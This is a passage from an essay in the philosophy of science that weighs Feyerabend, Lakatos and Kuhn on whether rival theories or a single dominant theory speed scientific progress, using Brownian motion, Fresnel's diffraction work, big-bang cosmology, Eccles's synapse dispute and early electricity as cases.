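This also answers Nägeli's objection. A gambler who bets a pound on each of a million fair games typically ends up about a thousand pounds ahead or behind, without anyone coordinating the games. Marian Smoluchowski, who reached the theory independently of Einstein, gave the rigorous version of this argument.

Water at 20 °C has a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds, so D for a grain of radius 0.5 micrometres is about 0.43 square micrometres per second. Over 60 seconds, 2Dt is about 52 square micrometres, and its square root gives a typical displacement of about 7 micrometres. Over four minutes the displacement would only double, because it grows with the square root of time. Dividing displacement by time therefore gives a different speed for each interval chosen, which is why nobody could measure the grain's actual speed this way.

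| Time between observations | Typical displacement | Apparent speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.2 micrometres | 0.12 micrometres per second |
| 1 second | 0.93 micrometres | 0.93 micrometres per second |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.093 micrometres | 9.3 micrometres per second |

The more often an observer records the grain's position, the faster the grain seems to move. According to the kinetic theory, its real speed along one line is about 2.6 millimetres per second, but it changes direction too quickly for a microscope to show this. Experimenters had been trying to measure speed, which was the wrong quantity. Einstein gave them displacement over a fixed time instead, which they could measure with a microscope and a clock.

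Einstein wrote in his 1905 paper that if people observed the predicted motion, classical thermodynamics could no longer apply exactly even to bodies large enough to see in a microscope. If they didn't, he wrote, that would be a weighty argument against the kinetic theory.

### Perrin's grains

The French physicist Jean Perrin took up the test. To use the formula he needed grains of known and nearly equal size, and he made them from gamboge, a dried vegetable latex that breaks up into tiny spheres when rubbed in water. He spun the mixture in a centrifuge repeatedly to separate the spheres by size. In one case, several months of work on a kilogram of gamboge gave him a few tenths of a gram of usable grains. To avoid favouring grains that were easier to see, he followed whichever one first appeared in the centre of the field of view.

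Mayo separates two questions that Perrin asked. One was whether the motion is completely irregular, as Einstein had assumed. In one experiment, Perrin marked the positions of grains every 30 seconds and collected 500 displacements. On paper, he shifted them to a common starting point, drew rings around it, and counted how many ended in each ring.

| Ring, from the centre outwards | Number expected by chance | Number found |
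|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 34 |
| 2 | 83 | 78 |
| 3 | 107 | 106 |
| 4 | 105 | 103 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 50 | 49 |
| 7 | 27 | 30 |
| 8 | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

The observed count in each ring is within five of the predicted count. Perrin also relied on the fact that neighbouring grains move independently of each other. A current or vibration would push neighbours in roughly the same direction, so their independent movement counted against outside causes in general, including ones nobody had thought of.

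Perrin also asked whether the displacements gave the right value for Avogadro's number. Physicists expected about 70 × 10²² from other evidence for the kinetic theory. Perrin and his assistants varied the conditions as much as they could. Their heaviest grains weighed more than 15,000 times as much as their lightest, and one of the liquids was over a hundred times as viscous as water. The estimates ran from 55 to 80 × 10²², and the longest series, with very uniform grains, gave 68.8 × 10²². This agreed well with the value physicists expected, though it was about 14 per cent above the modern value of 60.2 × 10²².

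The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had been a leading energeticist, one of the scientists who wanted to do physics in terms of energy and without atoms. In 1909 he announced that the new experiments had convinced him that atoms exist. Physicists kept the second law but replaced its strict form with a statistical one. The statistical law allows heat to turn into work spontaneously, but the chance of this is negligible on any large scale. Perrin gave the example of Brownian motion lifting bricks to build a house.

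### Did Gouy already have the refutation?

The timing of an earlier argument is a problem for Feyerabend's account. In 1888, seventeen years before Einstein's paper, the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy argued that Brownian motion contradicts the strict second law. He had found that the motion is the same on a firm support, at night and in the country, as on a table shaken by passing traffic. Friction constantly uses up the grains' energy, yet they never stop. If nothing outside the liquid keeps them going, the liquid's own heat must. Henri Poincaré repeated the point in a 1904 lecture and said that we can see heat turning into motion "under our eyes".

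Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, rejected Feyerabend's reading. He agreed that the raw observations didn't settle how to describe the motion, and that this was the real scientific difficulty. But he argued that scientists didn't need an alternative theory to justify a description that directly refutes thermodynamics, and at the time didn't think they needed one. He gave a successful alternative the smaller role of lending inductive support to that description. His case relied on Gouy's argument, which has no premise about molecules.

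The weak point in Gouy's argument is the claim that nothing outside the liquid supplies the energy. Gouy had ruled out the sources he could think of, but Couvalis (1988) argued in *Discussion* that the motion could still have come from a source nobody knew about. Couvalis concluded that the second law was not refuted, and could not have been, until experiments confirmed the remarkable predictions of some rival theory. His worry was reasonable, since radioactivity, discovered in 1896, turned out to be a source of energy that nobody had suspected.

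Sirtes and Oberheim argue that Gouy, a committed atomist, already had the rival theory, and that he could be confident he had excluded every other explanation only because he had it. They add that he persuaded only people who shared his atomism. Energeticists went on looking for other causes until Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions, which were exact enough to decide between the two theories. Sirtes and Oberheim also cite the end of Poincaré's lecture, where he said that nothing yet proved that the principles would not survive intact.

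Their second point is stronger than their first. Gouy's belief in atoms helps to explain why he took up the question, and perhaps why he was so sure of the answer, but an energeticist could have followed every step of his argument. Sirtes and Oberheim themselves grant that his experiments forced energeticists to recognise that the motion might refute their theory. Poincaré's closing remark is also weaker evidence than it looks, because his lecture was about the principles of physics in general and the second law was only one of them. Still, a well-informed person in 1904 could see the conflict and reasonably doubt that it was real, which was much harder to do a few years later.

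### Necessary or helpful?

Feyerabend's claim fails if it means that nobody could see the conflict without a rival, unless Gouy's atomism counts as essential to his argument. Couvalis's version, that nobody could have established the conflict without confirming a rival's predictions, is more plausible, but it holds Gouy to a stricter standard than Perrin. Perrin's results didn't strictly exclude an unknown source of energy either. Such a source would have had to act on each grain separately, vary in the right way with the grain's size and the liquid's viscosity, and happen to yield the expected value of Avogadro's number. This was so unlikely that hardly anyone took it seriously. The difference between 1888 and 1909 is therefore how improbable the remaining explanations were, and a rival theory isn't the only thing that can make them improbable.

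Mayo shows how much of the work experimenters could have done without a rival theory. The mistake about speed was a general one about measuring random processes. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had explained a similar mistake in 1854, when measurements of the speed of electricity in telegraph cables gave wildly different results. Perrin's test for irregularity used the mathematics of gambling, which was also available. So an experimenter in the 1870s who didn't believe in atoms could have measured displacements, found that they grow with the square root of time, and shown that neighbouring grains move independently. Together with the earlier experiments on outside causes, this would have been a serious case against the strict law.

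But in nearly eighty years of experiments on the motion, nobody found the simple law that governs it. Once people knew from theory what to look for, they found it within a few years. This still supports the claim that rival theories help, and in this case the refutation would probably have come much later without one. One case can't show how often this happens.

Even theories that turned out to be wrong contributed. Exner and others proposed that currents, surface tension or electrical effects caused Brownian motion, which prompted many of the experiments that ruled those causes out. Perrin later relied on the results. This fits Feyerabend's view, the subject of *Feyerabend's Theoretical Pluralism* (2021), that apparently false theories can still help us evaluate others.

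The history gives less support to proliferation as a policy. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed the kinetic theory to explain the behaviour of gases, not to compete with the second law. About forty years passed, from Boltzmann's work of 1866 to Einstein's paper, before anyone derived from the theory a prediction about suspended grains that an experimenter could check. Scientists who follow Feyerabend's advice should expect to support a rival for a long time before it yields such a test, and most rivals may never yield one.

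## When did rivals force each other to develop?

The kinetic theory owed little of its success to debate with the energeticists. Lakatos had in mind a closer contest, in which two camps work on the same phenomena and each has to answer what the other produces. Physicists had such a contest over whether light is a wave, astronomers over whether the universe had a beginning, and physiologists over how nerve cells signal to each other. Each camp did some work that it is unlikely to have done without an opponent, although several of the most celebrated results would probably have come anyway.

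### Light and the spot in the shadow

When Augustin Fresnel, a French road engineer, began experimenting with light in 1815, most leading physicists in Paris thought that light was a stream of particles. They thought fringes appeared at the border of a shadow because the object's edge exerted forces on particles passing close to it. Fresnel thought that light was a wave, and that fringes appeared where waves arrived in step or out of step. He designed some of his experiments to challenge the particle theory. If the edge exerted a force, a thick edge should bend light differently from a thin one, so he compared the fringes made by the sharp edge of a razor with those made by its back, and found no difference. He would have had little reason to make this comparison if he had not known about the particle theory.

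In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for work on diffraction, the bending of light round obstacles. Three of the five jurors, Pierre-Simon Laplace, Jean-Baptiste Biot and Siméon Denis Poisson, favoured the particle theory of light, while a fourth, François Arago, supported Fresnel. In his entry, Fresnel gave a general method for calculating the brightness at a given place. He treated every unobstructed point of a wave as a new source, added up the waves reaching that place, allowing for whether they were in step, and squared the total.

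Poisson applied the method to the shadow of a small round disc and got the strange result that the centre of the shadow should be about as bright as if the disc were not there.

1. Divide the wave outside the disc into rings, so that light from each ring travels half a wavelength further to the centre of the shadow than light from the ring inside it.
2. Light from neighbouring rings arrives out of step and nearly cancels. The contributions alternate in sign and shrink very slowly, and a sum of that kind comes to about half its first term.
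3. Without the disc, the rings start from the middle instead of from the disc's edge, and the sum is again about half its first term.
4. The two first terms are nearly equal if the disc is small compared with its distance from the shadow, so the brightness is nearly the same.

Poisson also found that light passing through a round hole can leave a dark spot at the centre, for example when the hole lets through exactly two rings. For a distant source, a hole of radius a and light of wavelength λ, this happens at a distance of a²/(2λ) behind the hole. With a hole one millimetre in radius and orange light of 0.0006 millimetres, the dark spot should appear at about 83 centimetres.

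Arago did the disc experiment and saw the bright spot. Big Think's *A 200 year old lesson* retells the popular story that Poisson had derived the spot to show that the wave theory was absurd, and that the observation humiliated him. The newsletter of the Académie des sciences also tells the story, including the claim that the Academy then accepted the wave theory, but adds that some historians consider it embellished. One of them, Dominique Pestre, describes Poisson as dazzled by the elegance and mathematical consistency of Fresnel's work.

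Pestre was drawing on the philosopher John Worrall, a former student of Lakatos. In *Fresnel, Poisson and the White Spot* (1989), Worrall argued that the spot did much less to win acceptance for the wave theory than legend says. Arago's report for the jury treated it briefly, as one success among others. The report gave at least as much attention to how closely Fresnel's formula matched the fringes beside straight edges, which had been known since the seventeenth century. The jury gave Fresnel the prize in 1819 for his account of diffraction, but the three leading sceptics, Laplace, Biot and Poisson, went on believing in particles. Philosophers still disagree about the case. *State of the field*, a review of work on why prediction matters, compares Ronald Giere's 1983 reading with Worrall's opposing one and concludes that it is hard to tell whether the scientists involved gave predictions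 special weight. But Worrall has the stronger case on the narrower question of the spot's influence, because it did not convince those three sceptics.

Whether an opponent was needed to find the spot is a separate question from whether the spot persuaded people. Fresnel had already supplied the formula, and Poisson worked out one application. Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and duhemian realism*, notes that Fresnel also derived the spot, by a different route. Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Maraldi had seen such spots early in the eighteenth century, but no theory then gave anyone a reason to remember them. Poisson therefore probably brought the prediction forward by months or a few years. If Pestre's description is right, he may have made it as an able mathematician examining an interesting formula, and a juror on either side could have done the same.

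Supporters of the particle theory of light helped the wave theory develop by discovering polarisation. In 1808 Étienne-Louis Malus found that light reflected from glass looks different through a crystal depending on how the crystal is turned. He supposed that particles of light have sides and that reflection lines them up. The discovery was a problem for Fresnel and other wave theorists, who had assumed that light vibrates along its direction of travel, as sound does. Such a wave has no sides. Thomas Young suggested in 1817 that part of the vibration might be sideways, and in 1821 Fresnel proposed that all of it is. Fresnel then used this idea to build a theory of how light travels through crystals. In 1832 William Rowan Hamilton used that theory to predict that certain crystals would spread a single ray into a hollow cone, and Humphrey Lloyd soon observed the cone.

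This is better evidence of forced development than the spot is. Huygens had noticed a similar effect in 1690 and admitted he couldn't explain it, so the wave theorists would have had to face the problem eventually. But they had left it alone for more than a century. Malus and Biot, guided by the idea of particles with sides, found so many new effects that nobody could ignore them any longer. By the time of Hamilton's prediction, the particle theory had few active defenders, yet the wave programme was still producing striking results.

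### The universe with and without a beginning

In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow and his colleagues developed what people now call the big-bang theory. They proposed that the universe had expanded from a hot, dense state, and that its first minutes were hot enough to build the chemical elements. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle, working in Cambridge, instead proposed the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and looks much the same at all times. Since the universe is expanding, the theory requires new matter to appear to keep the density constant. If space expands at a rate H and has density ρ, each unit of volume needs 3Hρ of new matter per unit of time. With modern figures, that is about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, which no laboratory could have detected.

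The steady-state theory was appealing partly because its rival, the Big Bang theory, had a problem with the age of the universe. Under that theory, the measured rate of expansion implied that the universe was about two billion years old, younger than the oldest rocks on Earth. Astronomers later found that they had badly underestimated the distances to galaxies, and correcting the error resolved the conflict.

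The steady-state theory gave Hoyle a strong reason to keep working on how stars make elements, because a universe that was never hot can't have made them at the start. But the theory can't have given him the idea, although his work is often presented as the great by-product of this contest. His first paper on the subject, *The Synthesis of the Elements from Hydrogen*, appeared in 1946, two years before the theory.

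Gamow's side also had trouble explaining how elements heavier than helium formed. Helium has a mass of four units, and no stable nucleus has a mass of five or eight, so a process that adds one particle at a time gets stuck at helium. Edwin Salpeter proposed in 1952 that three helium nuclei could combine into carbon in the cores of old stars. Hoyle calculated that this would be much too slow unless the carbon nucleus had an excited state at about 7.7 million electronvolts, and in 1953 he persuaded Ward Whaling's group at the California Institute of Technology to look for it. The group found it close to that energy. In 1957 Hoyle, Margaret Burbidge, Geoffrey Burbidge and William Fowler published a full account of how stars make the heavier elements.

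Most of this would have happened without a dispute about cosmology. Salpeter was working on stars, and so was Hoyle when he made his prediction about carbon. That prediction follows from the existence of carbon, whether or not the universe had a beginning. In 1952, Paul Merrill had found technetium in certain stars. All forms of technetium decay within a few million years, so those stars must have made it recently. Alastair Cameron, working separately in Canada, reached many of the same conclusions in the same year as Hoyle's group.

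Helium is a better example of one side driving the other. It makes up about a quarter of the ordinary matter in the universe. A galaxy as bright for its mass as the sun would turn only about a tenth of its matter into helium in ten billion years, and our own galaxy is dimmer for its mass than that. Anyone who accepted a hot beginning could say the rest formed in the first few minutes, but a steady-state theorist had to find another source. In *The Mystery of the Cosmic Helium Abundance* (1964), Hoyle and Roger Tayler concluded that ordinary stars could not have made enough. The remaining explanations were a hot beginning or a population of very massive objects that nobody had seen. Hoyle's commitment to the steady-state theory thus led him to some of the best evidence for a hot beginning.

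Martin Ryle, a Cambridge radio astronomer who opposed Hoyle, attacked the steady-state theory by counting radio sources. Suppose that sources of equal power fill space evenly.

1. The number of sources within a distance d is proportional to d³.
2. The strength S of the signal from a source is proportional to 1/d².
3. The number of sources stronger than S is therefore proportional to 1/S^1.5.

A telescope that can detect signals four times weaker can detect sources twice as far away, and should pick up eight times as many. In a steady-state universe it should find fewer than that, because expansion weakens distant sources further. In 1955 Ryle's group announced that the number of sources rose as about the cube of the sensitivity, which implies 64 times as many. If so, sources had been more common or more powerful in the past, so the universe had changed.

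Bernard Mills and Bruce Slee surveyed part of the same sky from Sydney and found that their list hardly matched the Cambridge one. The Cambridge telescope had blurred faint sources together and recorded many of the blends as single objects. By 1961, better surveys had brought the exponent down to about 1.8, or about twelve times as many sources. That was still too many for the steady-state theory, although Hoyle and Jayant Narlikar suggested that an uneven distribution of galaxies might explain the excess. Radio astronomers would have surveyed the sky whatever cosmologists believed, but the contest gave them a reason to count faint sources carefully. It probably also made Ryle announce a result before his data could support it.

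In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories in New Jersey reported a faint microwave signal coming from every direction, equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. They had been trying to explain noise in an antenna Bell had built for satellite communication. Robert Dicke's group at nearby Princeton recognised the signal as heat left over from a hot early universe. Most astronomers gave up the steady-state theory over the next few years.

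Neither the search for the noise nor its explanation depended on the steady-state theory. Dicke's colleagues were already building an instrument to look for the radiation, and they published their own measurement within a year. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who worked with Gamow, had already predicted in 1948 that the background temperature would be about five degrees. The two sides argued about the origin of the universe for the next seventeen years, but having a rival did not lead either of them to organise a search for this radiation, the observation that would do most to decide the matter.

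### Sparks or chemicals between nerve cells

Nerve cells pass signals to each other and to muscles at junctions called synapses. By the 1930s Otto Loewi and the English physiologist Henry Dale had strong evidence that nerves outside the brain and spinal cord act by releasing chemicals, in particular acetylcholine. John Eccles, an Australian who had trained at Oxford, thought the fast signals were electrical, with the current in one cell directly exciting the next. This account mainly follows Curtis and Andersen's *John Carew Eccles 1903-1997*.

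Eccles had two good reasons to doubt chemical transmission. First, a chemical that slows the heart takes effect far more slowly than signals cross synapses in the spinal cord. Second, the drug physostigmine, which stops the body from breaking down acetylcholine, ought to prolong any response that acetylcholine causes, but when Eccles tried it on a cluster of nerve cells outside the spinal cord, the fast part of the response lasted no longer. He argued with the supporters of chemical transmission at many meetings of the Physiological Society until he left Oxford for Sydney in 1937.

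John Eccles wavered more than people sometimes suggest. After detailed work with Bernard Katz and Stephen Kuffler in Sydney, he seemed to accept that acetylcholine carries the signal from nerve to muscle. But by 1945 he again thought that chemicals played little or no part there.

In May 1945 Karl Popper, then teaching in Christchurch, spent a week lecturing in Dunedin, where Eccles was professor of physiology. Popper convinced him to state his hypotheses clearly enough for an experiment to refute them. That December, in *An electrical hypothesis of synaptic and neuromuscular transmission*, Eccles admitted that nobody had stated the electrical view precisely enough for a crucial test, then did so himself and proposed several tests. He also complained that the rival view had survived its troubles with physostigmine only through ad hoc additions. (*Eccles, John (1903-1997)*, an encyclopedia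 entry, dates the two men's first meeting to 1946, which is too late for Popper to have influenced the paper.)

In 1946 Eccles and Chandler Brooks recorded electrical activity outside nerve cells in the spinal cords of cats and judged that the results agreed closely with his predictions. The next year they extended the hypothesis to inhibition, in which one nerve cell makes another less likely to fire. They proposed that a small intermediate cell, the Golgi cell, receives the incoming signal but does not fire, and that weak currents from its endings inhibit the next cell. Experiments with drugs on frog muscle and Kuffler's results then convinced Eccles that transmission from nerve to muscle was chemical after all. In 1949 he restated the electrical hypothesis for the spinal cord alone. By Lakatos's standard that was a bad sign, because he had saved the hypothesis by claiming less.

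To test what remained, Eccles needed to record from inside a nerve cell. Lawrence Brock made fine glass electrodes, John Coombs built the electronics, and the three succeeded in June 1951. On 20 August they recorded inhibition. The voltage changed in the opposite direction to the one the Golgi-cell hypothesis implied. Eccles at once declared his hypothesis false and accepted that both excitation and inhibition in the spinal cord were chemical. Dale, who had remained his friend, compared him to Saul on the road to Damascus.

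The experiment illustrates Popper's view well, but it does not fully explain Eccles's conversion. The recording of 20 August counted against the Golgi-cell account of inhibition. The excitatory signals recorded in June had the direction both sides expected, so they gave no reason to drop the electrical account of excitation. Eccles dropped it anyway, presumably because once inhibition had to be chemical, a chemical theory of both was the simplest one left. He could do so because Dale's side had already been building such a theory for two decades.

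Todman (2008), in *Henry Dale and the Discovery of Chemical Synaptic Transmission*, credits Eccles's arguments with leading him and others to the key experiments that confirmed the chemical view. That is fair for the drug experiments and the precise prediction about inhibition, but the recordings would have come soon anyway. Other researchers had already put electrodes inside squid nerve fibres and muscle fibres, and Stuart and Brownstone (2011), in *The beginning of intracellular recording in spinal neurons*, report that Walter Woodbury and Harry Patton in Seattle also recorded from inside spinal nerve cells in 1952. Eccles's contribution was to commit in advance to which way the voltage should go. Without that commitment, physiologists might have taken several more experiments to agree on what the recording meant.

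The electrical theory, which had lost, turned out to be partly right. Later in the 1950s Edwin Furshpan and David Potter showed that current passes directly from cell to cell at one large synapse in crayfish. Researchers later found electrical synapses in mammals, including in the brain, though chemical ones are far more common. Eccles's theory and that of Dale's supporters were incompatible only as long as each side claimed to explain all the synapses in dispute. Arguing over which mechanism was the general one made it easy to overlook that both might exist, but the delay was short, since Furshpan and Potter reported their result only six years after Eccles changed his mind.

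### How much can chosen cases prove?

People remember these contests because something came of them, so they are a poor sample. Suppose a historian sorted 400 episodes in science as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more programmes | 20 | 180 |
| One programme | 20 | 180 |

Rivals make no difference in this table, since a tenth of the episodes progress quickly with or without them. But a writer who collects famous contests will draw nearly all of them from the 20 episodes in the top left, and will conclude that competition speeds up progress. Judging its effect also requires looking at long disputes that led nowhere and at fields that did well or badly with a single theory.

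In *Beyond footnotes*, Schindler discusses a related dilemma posed by the philosopher Joseph Pitt. A case picked because it fits a claim gives the claim little support, but a philosopher who starts from the cases can't generalise from only two or three. Thomas Nickles compared case studies to the Bible, in which a determined reader can find support for almost anything. Lakatos was sometimes careless with his examples. He wrote as though Prout had known that chlorine's atomic weight was 35.5 and had defied the figure, but said in a footnote that Prout believed it was 36.

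Schindler thinks that critics make too much of this. Other scholars can check a case and add others, and philosophers have learned a good deal by arguing over the same episode for decades. Hudson (2006), in *The Relevance of History to Philosophy of Science*, also defends the use of case studies as evidence, which Pitt doubts. Worrall's work on the bright spot supports Schindler and Hudson, since he corrected a legend by going back to the documents. But checking each case more carefully doesn't make the sample representative, because even a hundred accurate accounts of famous contests would leave out the forgotten ones.

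Even in a well-chosen case, nobody can observe what would have happened without the rivalry, such as how fast cosmology would have advanced if Hoyle had had no opponents. Independent discoveries partly make up for this. If a team with no stake in a contest was about to reach the same result within a year, the contest can't have brought it forward by much more than that. By this test, the steady-state theory did little to hasten the discovery of the background radiation. The test is less reliable for Eccles, because the Seattle group worked in a field that his quarrel with Dale had helped to shape. It also can't measure the work that scientists didn't do because they were busy with the contest. Some of the people who spent the late 1950s arguing about faulty source counts might have used the time better.

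A group around the philosopher Larry Laudan tried to do this kind of work systematically. In 1986 Laudan, in *Scientific Change*, a paper with seven co-authors, took the theories of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and others apart into separate claims that historians could check. The list used the neutral term "guiding assumptions" for what Lakatos called a research programme and Kuhn a paradigm. On competition, the theorists disagreed about the first two of the following points and agreed on the third:

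- Competition between sets of guiding assumptions is the exception (Kuhn), or it is the rule (Lakatos, Laudan and Feyerabend).
- Periods of rivalry alternate with periods of consensus (Kuhn), or rivalry persists without long periods of consensus (Feyerabend, Laudan and Lakatos).
- Scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless an alternative is available (all four).

Historians then compared claims from the list with particular episodes. *Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan and Laudan, 1988) collected the results. Its first studies cover Galileo, Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether, and the vortex theory that Descartes's followers defended against Newton. The editors concluded that large-scale theories exist and matter in the physical sciences. They found no good support for the idea that novel predictions are especially important or that scientists can disregard anomalies.

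If that conclusion holds, it counts against Lakatos, who measured progress by novel predictions. It also fits what Worrall found about the bright spot. But Lakatos wanted a standard as well as a description, and how scientists react to predictions doesn't settle whether they ought to value them. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, also describes practical limits of the project. The cases all came from the physical sciences, and a single author wrote up each one. Nickles objected that useful methods nearly always depend on the subject and the circumstances, so searching for general rules may be a mistake.

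The larger gap is that none of the claims about competition addresses whether fields with rivals advance faster than fields without them. The claims concern how common competition is and whether scientists need an alternative before they reject a theory, so even a flawless test of them would not have settled the question of speed.

Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, examined the hypothesis that scientists reject a theory only if they accept an alternative. Kuhn had argued for it from the fact that every theory faces anomalies. Kline replied that this shows at most that no anomaly refutes a theory conclusively, and that scientists can reasonably reject a theory on weaker grounds, for example when the auxiliary assumptions are extremely probable.

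One of Kline's examples is from the 1830s, when David Brewster thought that the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight arose because gases in the sun's atmosphere absorb certain colours. James Forbes reasoned that light from the sun's edge passes through more of that atmosphere and should show more and broader lines. Forbes saw no difference during an eclipse in 1836, and scientists, including Brewster, gave up the explanation even though they had no other. Kline treats this as a rejected hypothesis, not a rejected theory. As an example of a rejected theory, he cites Maxwell, who could find no internal structure for molecules that would make the kinetic theory give the right heat capacities for all gases, and concluded that the theory was beyond repair.

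These cases show that people sometimes reject an idea without having a replacement, but both of the rejected ideas were largely right. Gases around the sun do absorb the missing colours, as Gustav Kirchhoff's work of 1859 led physicists to accept. Forbes had wrongly assumed that the extra path at the sun's edge would make a visible difference. The kinetic theory's trouble with heat capacities came from the classical mechanics that Maxwell used for motions inside the molecule, and physicists needed quantum theory to fix it. Kline's third example, Newton's refutation of the accepted law of refraction, was more successful, but Newton had his own theory of colours to offer. So Kline's cases count against Kuhn's account of how scientists behave, but they give some support to Lakatos's advice to scientists.

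## Does science move faster when one theory dominates?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn accepted that scientists replace a theory only after a contest with a rival, but he thought such contests should be rare. He believed scientists usually make more progress when they use the theory they share instead of arguing about it.

This normal science depends on a paradigm. Kuhn mainly used the word to mean an achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that a community accepts as its model for choosing and solving problems.

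### Electricity before and after Franklin

In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were nearly as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some experimenters took attraction as basic, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Those who thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors struggled to explain attraction and repulsion.

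Each writer had to start again from the foundations, and addressed much of his book to the other schools. Researchers studying electricity didn't even agree on which facts mattered. Bits of chaff fly towards a rubbed glass rod and then bounce off, which is a simple demonstration of electrical repulsion, but almost none of the early accounts mentioned the bounce because it looked mechanical.

Investigators who believed electricity was a fluid tried to collect it in bottles, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin explained the jar by supposing that its inside gains as much fluid as its outside loses. This explanation was the best argument for his theory, and most electricians then adopted it, although the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

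Over the next half-century, by Kuhn's account, electricians found few new kinds of electrical phenomena but learned to measure the ones they knew. They built much more sensitive detectors and found reliable ways to measure charge. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb found that the force between small charged bodies falls with the square of the distance. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure electrical forces with ordinary balances and found no simple rule, because the simple law appears only when the bodies are small compared with the gap between them. Between two large charged plates held close together, for example, the force hardly changes with distance. Experimenters had little reason to use small, well-separated bodies until they believed that every particle of the fluid acts on every other at a distance. Coulomb's contemporaries shared this belief, and several of them had predicted his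 result. Kuhn remarks later in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that it surprised no one.

The example shows that agreement helped electricians measure, but it is weaker evidence that agreement sped up the whole field. The Leyden jar, the most important discovery in the story, came from one of several competing schools before any agreement existed. Instruments and mathematics were also improving for other reasons in the eighteenth century, and comparing the field before and after agreement can't separate their effects from the effect of agreement.

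Electricians also agreed less than the word "paradigm" suggests. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there are two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. Kuhn thought the dispute did no harm, because they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions. If he was right, electricians needed to agree on how to do their research, but not on what electricity is.

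### What researchers can do once they agree

Researchers who share a theory can leave its foundations to textbooks and start their own work where the textbooks stop. Kuhn thought this made them faster, but he thought their confidence mattered more. People will spend years and a lot of money on a measurement only if they are sure there is something definite to measure.

Newton's theory implies that the strength of gravity depends on a single constant. Two one-kilogram masses a metre apart attract each other with a force equal to the weight of about seven billionths of a gram. Nobody who merely wondered whether this force existed would have gone to much trouble to find it. Henry Cavendish measured it in the 1790s, a century after the *Principia*, and outstanding experimenters have kept improving the measurement since. Kuhn's other examples include the special telescopes built to look for the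 yearly shift of the stars and the giant detector built to show that the neutrino, a nearly undetectable particle, exists.

Kuhn called the problems of normal science puzzles because researchers assume, as with a crossword, that a solution exists and that failing to find it is the researcher's fault. He argued that working this way helps researchers discover when their theory is wrong, because "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm" (quoted in Sirtes and Oberheim). People can be surprised by a measurement only if they had a definite expectation, and the more exact the expectation, the smaller the discrepancy they can notice.

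Mercury's orbit supports Kuhn's account. The unexplained 43 arcseconds a century are less than one per cent of the orbit's observed advance, and Le Verrier could find them only because he trusted Newton's theory enough to calculate the rest. If astronomers had still been debating whether planets attract each other, he would have had no reason to do so much arithmetic and couldn't have interpreted what was left over. Brownian motion fits the account less well, because physicists who shared a precise theory of heat observed it for decades without agreeing that it was an anomaly.

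### Alternatives for a crisis

Kuhn defended this view most fully in answer to critics. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) collects the papers from a July 1965 London symposium on Kuhn's and Popper's views, and replies that Lakatos, Feyerabend and Kuhn finished in 1969.

By then Kuhn had made clear that his advice was only for mature sciences. A field becomes mature, he wrote, when it has a theory that meets four conditions:

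- The theory yields concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena.
- For some interesting part of that range, the predictions succeed consistently.
- The theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving them is hard enough to demand great talent.

Kuhn thought constant criticism and fresh starts were the best strategy for a field without a theory that works. His examples were chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his day. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend reports that social scientists had told him they now knew how to turn their field into a science, by restricting criticism and allowing only one comprehensive theory. Kuhn replied that anyone who drew this lesson had badly misread him. Agreement comes from having a theory that works, and forbidding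 the alternatives cannot produce one.

Once a field has a dominant theory, Kuhn wanted its members to save new theories mainly for a crisis, when the best scientists have repeatedly failed to solve a problem that the theory ought to solve. This was partly because most announcements of a theory's failure turn out to be wrong, as somebody later explains the anomaly within the theory. Scientists who build an alternative around every anomaly will therefore waste most of their effort. Kuhn also thought that a crisis gives scientists a specific problem to work on. He wrote that he shared David Bohm's discontent with quantum theory, but thought that nobody was likely to resolve its paradoxes before connecting them with a concrete technical puzzle in physics.

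This strategy would fail if scientists all judged alike. If they all gave up on a theory at the same moment, nobody would be left to explain the anomaly within it, and if none of them gave up, nobody would build a replacement. Kuhn argued that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth but weigh them differently, so some give up on a theory long before others, which spreads the group's risk. He dismissed as absurd the alternative of calculating how probable each theory is and assigning a matching share of the profession to it.

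So Kuhn's case for a single theory also supports some variety. In his account, a few restless people provide the insurance that Lakatos and Feyerabend wanted from organised rivals. Whether a few are enough depends on how long an alternative takes to develop. The kinetic theory took forty years, which suggests that a crisis can be late to start work on an alternative.

### What the critics replied

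Popper thanked Kuhn for pointing out normal science, which he admitted he had seen only dimly, but called it a danger to science and to civilisation. He said the normal scientist was "a person one ought to be sorry for", because his teachers had trained him to apply a technique without asking why it works. This reminded Popper of a complaint he had heard around 1933 from the physicist Philipp Frank that his engineering students wanted only facts they could apply and were uneasy with any theory that was not generally accepted.

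He also denied that Kuhn's pattern is typical. He thought it fit astronomy fairly well but not the theory of matter, where atomists and believers in continuous matter had argued fruitfully since antiquity. He added that few scientists in the history books were "normal" in Kuhn's sense. This point is weak, because historians mostly record unusual scientists and Kuhn's claim was about ordinary ones.

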